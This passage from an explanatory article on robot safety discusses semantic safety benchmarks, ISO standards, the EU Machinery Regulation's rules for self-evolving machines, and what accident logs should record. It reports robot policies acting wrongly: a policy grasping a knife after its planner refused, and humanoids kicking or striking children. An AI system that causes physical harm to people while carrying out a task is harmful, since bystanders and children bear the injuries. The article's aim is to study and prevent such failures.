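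The model therefore disagreed with people on nearly one judgement in six. The share should be lower in an ordinary kitchen, where most decisions are easier than the test questions. Some of the disagreements may be on questions where people also differ with each other, and newer models may do better. But people would not accept a robot that made the wrong decision about a knife even once in a thousand times.

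A second version of the benchmark added videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, and limits on what a particular robot may do, such as how much weight it may lift. The videos come closer to the problem a robot faces in practice, because it has to recognise a danger in time to prevent harm, for example before a child picks up a knife.

A model can also give the right answer while the robot it controls does the wrong thing. If a planner rejects a request to hand a child a knife and outputs an instruction to hand over a spoon instead, the policy may still pick up a knife that lies where the spoon usually does, as π0.5 often did with other objects in the swapped-object tests. A test of semantic safety therefore has to include what the arm does, using a blunt copy of the knife and a dummy in place of the child.

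Owners can lock knives away, and designers can give the robot a gripper too weak to lift a full kettle. Both measures reduce the risk without relying on anyone's judgement. They also rule out some useful work, but they remain effective when the robot's policy produces an action nobody expected.

### What the rules require

ISO's standards divide robots by where they work. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition already includes hazards from wrong autonomous decisions and from people being unaware of a robot. The second hazard closely matches the Macau incident.

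Humanoids don't fit this division well, since the same model could stack bins in a factory and serve customers in a shop. Agility Robotics says it is helping to write ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance, and that the work is still in progress. Engineers who know how these robots fall are well placed to write it, but the company also sells the robots, so it has an interest in requirements that its own products can meet. Because the standard covers industrial robots, it would not by itself settle what is safe in a home or at a tourist attraction.

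ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Manufacturers must include in the risk assessment any hazards from the intended evolution of that behaviour that they can foresee when they put the machine on the market.

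It is unclear how many learned robots this phrase covers. A policy that keeps training in a customer's kitchen surely evolves, but one whose values the developer fixed before sale arguably doesn't, even though it may do things that nobody foresaw. GEN-1.5 is harder to classify because it can copy a new task from a demonstration in its memory window while its values stay the same. If a robot changes only when its maker sends an update, it is also unclear which version the original assessment covered.

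For machines that do fall under the phrase, the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer can enforce a movement space with geometry, as a safety filter does. Defining the task is much harder, because a request such as "clear the table" leaves so much unspecified. A broad definition permits almost any action, and narrowing it rules out the improvisation that companies advertise.

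The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate what it is going to do and why in a way that operators can understand. Manufacturers must consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Under a rule like this, the Macau robot's safety would still need to be examined even though it did not touch the woman. But the machine only has to make itself clear to operators, and she was a passer-by.

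Digit 5 gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal. These signals help a worker decide whether to step back. To meet the "why" part of the requirement, they would also have to show her that the robot is sitting down because she is there.

### What a log has to record

After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what moved the robot and why nothing stopped it. A video from the crowd shows neither. For a learned policy, a useful log would contain:

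- the camera images and joint readings that the policy received, and the instruction or prompt
- the exact version of the policy, and the random numbers from which it generated the movement
- the command it proposed, the command that the safety filter sent, and the position that each joint reached
- who or what was in control at each moment, including every command from a remote operator
- where the system detected people, and which safety functions were on, off or triggered

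The log also needs to include the random numbers the policy used, which are easy to forget. Without them, investigators may rerun a policy such as π0.7 a hundred times and never see the movement that hurt someone. All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. If the timestamps on the operator's commands are off by half a second, a movement he triggered may look like one the robot started by itself.

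For the kick in Xinjiang, such a log could separate explanations that look the same on video:

| What the log might show | Probable cause | Who could have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|
| The leg followed the planned routine exactly | The boy was within reach of the routine | Whoever set the distance to the crowd |
| An operator started the spin with the boy in view | A badly timed command | The operator, or whoever trained him |
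| The leg went further than its command | A mechanical fault or a slip | The maker, or whoever maintained the robot |
| The balance program moved the leg to prevent a fall | A correction that took no account of people | The maker, and whoever allowed people so close |
| The robot detected the boy, but no stop followed | A protective function was missing, off or broken | The maker, or whoever switched it off |

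More than one row can apply. Legal liability is a separate question from who could have prevented the injury, and it depends on the country, the contracts and what each party should have known. Without the log, each party can blame another. RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026) reports, citing Chinese state media, that a five-year-old girl in China lost four teeth when a humanoid robot struck her. Nine months later, there was still no agreement on compensation.

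The EU regulation requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep that data available for a year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software has to cover five years. Both records are meant to show the authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules. An injured family might have to go to court to get the same data, and if the dispute had already lasted nine months, they would have only three months left before the one-year records could be deleted.

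The required records also concern the safety system, which may have worked perfectly while the policy handed over a knife. To explain why the robot did that, investigators would need the policy's inputs and outputs. Storing every camera image from a home for a year would seriously invade privacy, so a robot could overwrite its detailed log every few minutes and save it only after a collision, a fall, an emergency stop or a complaint. The owner would need a button to report a complaint, because the robot's sensors would detect nothing wrong if it handed a child a knife without touching her.
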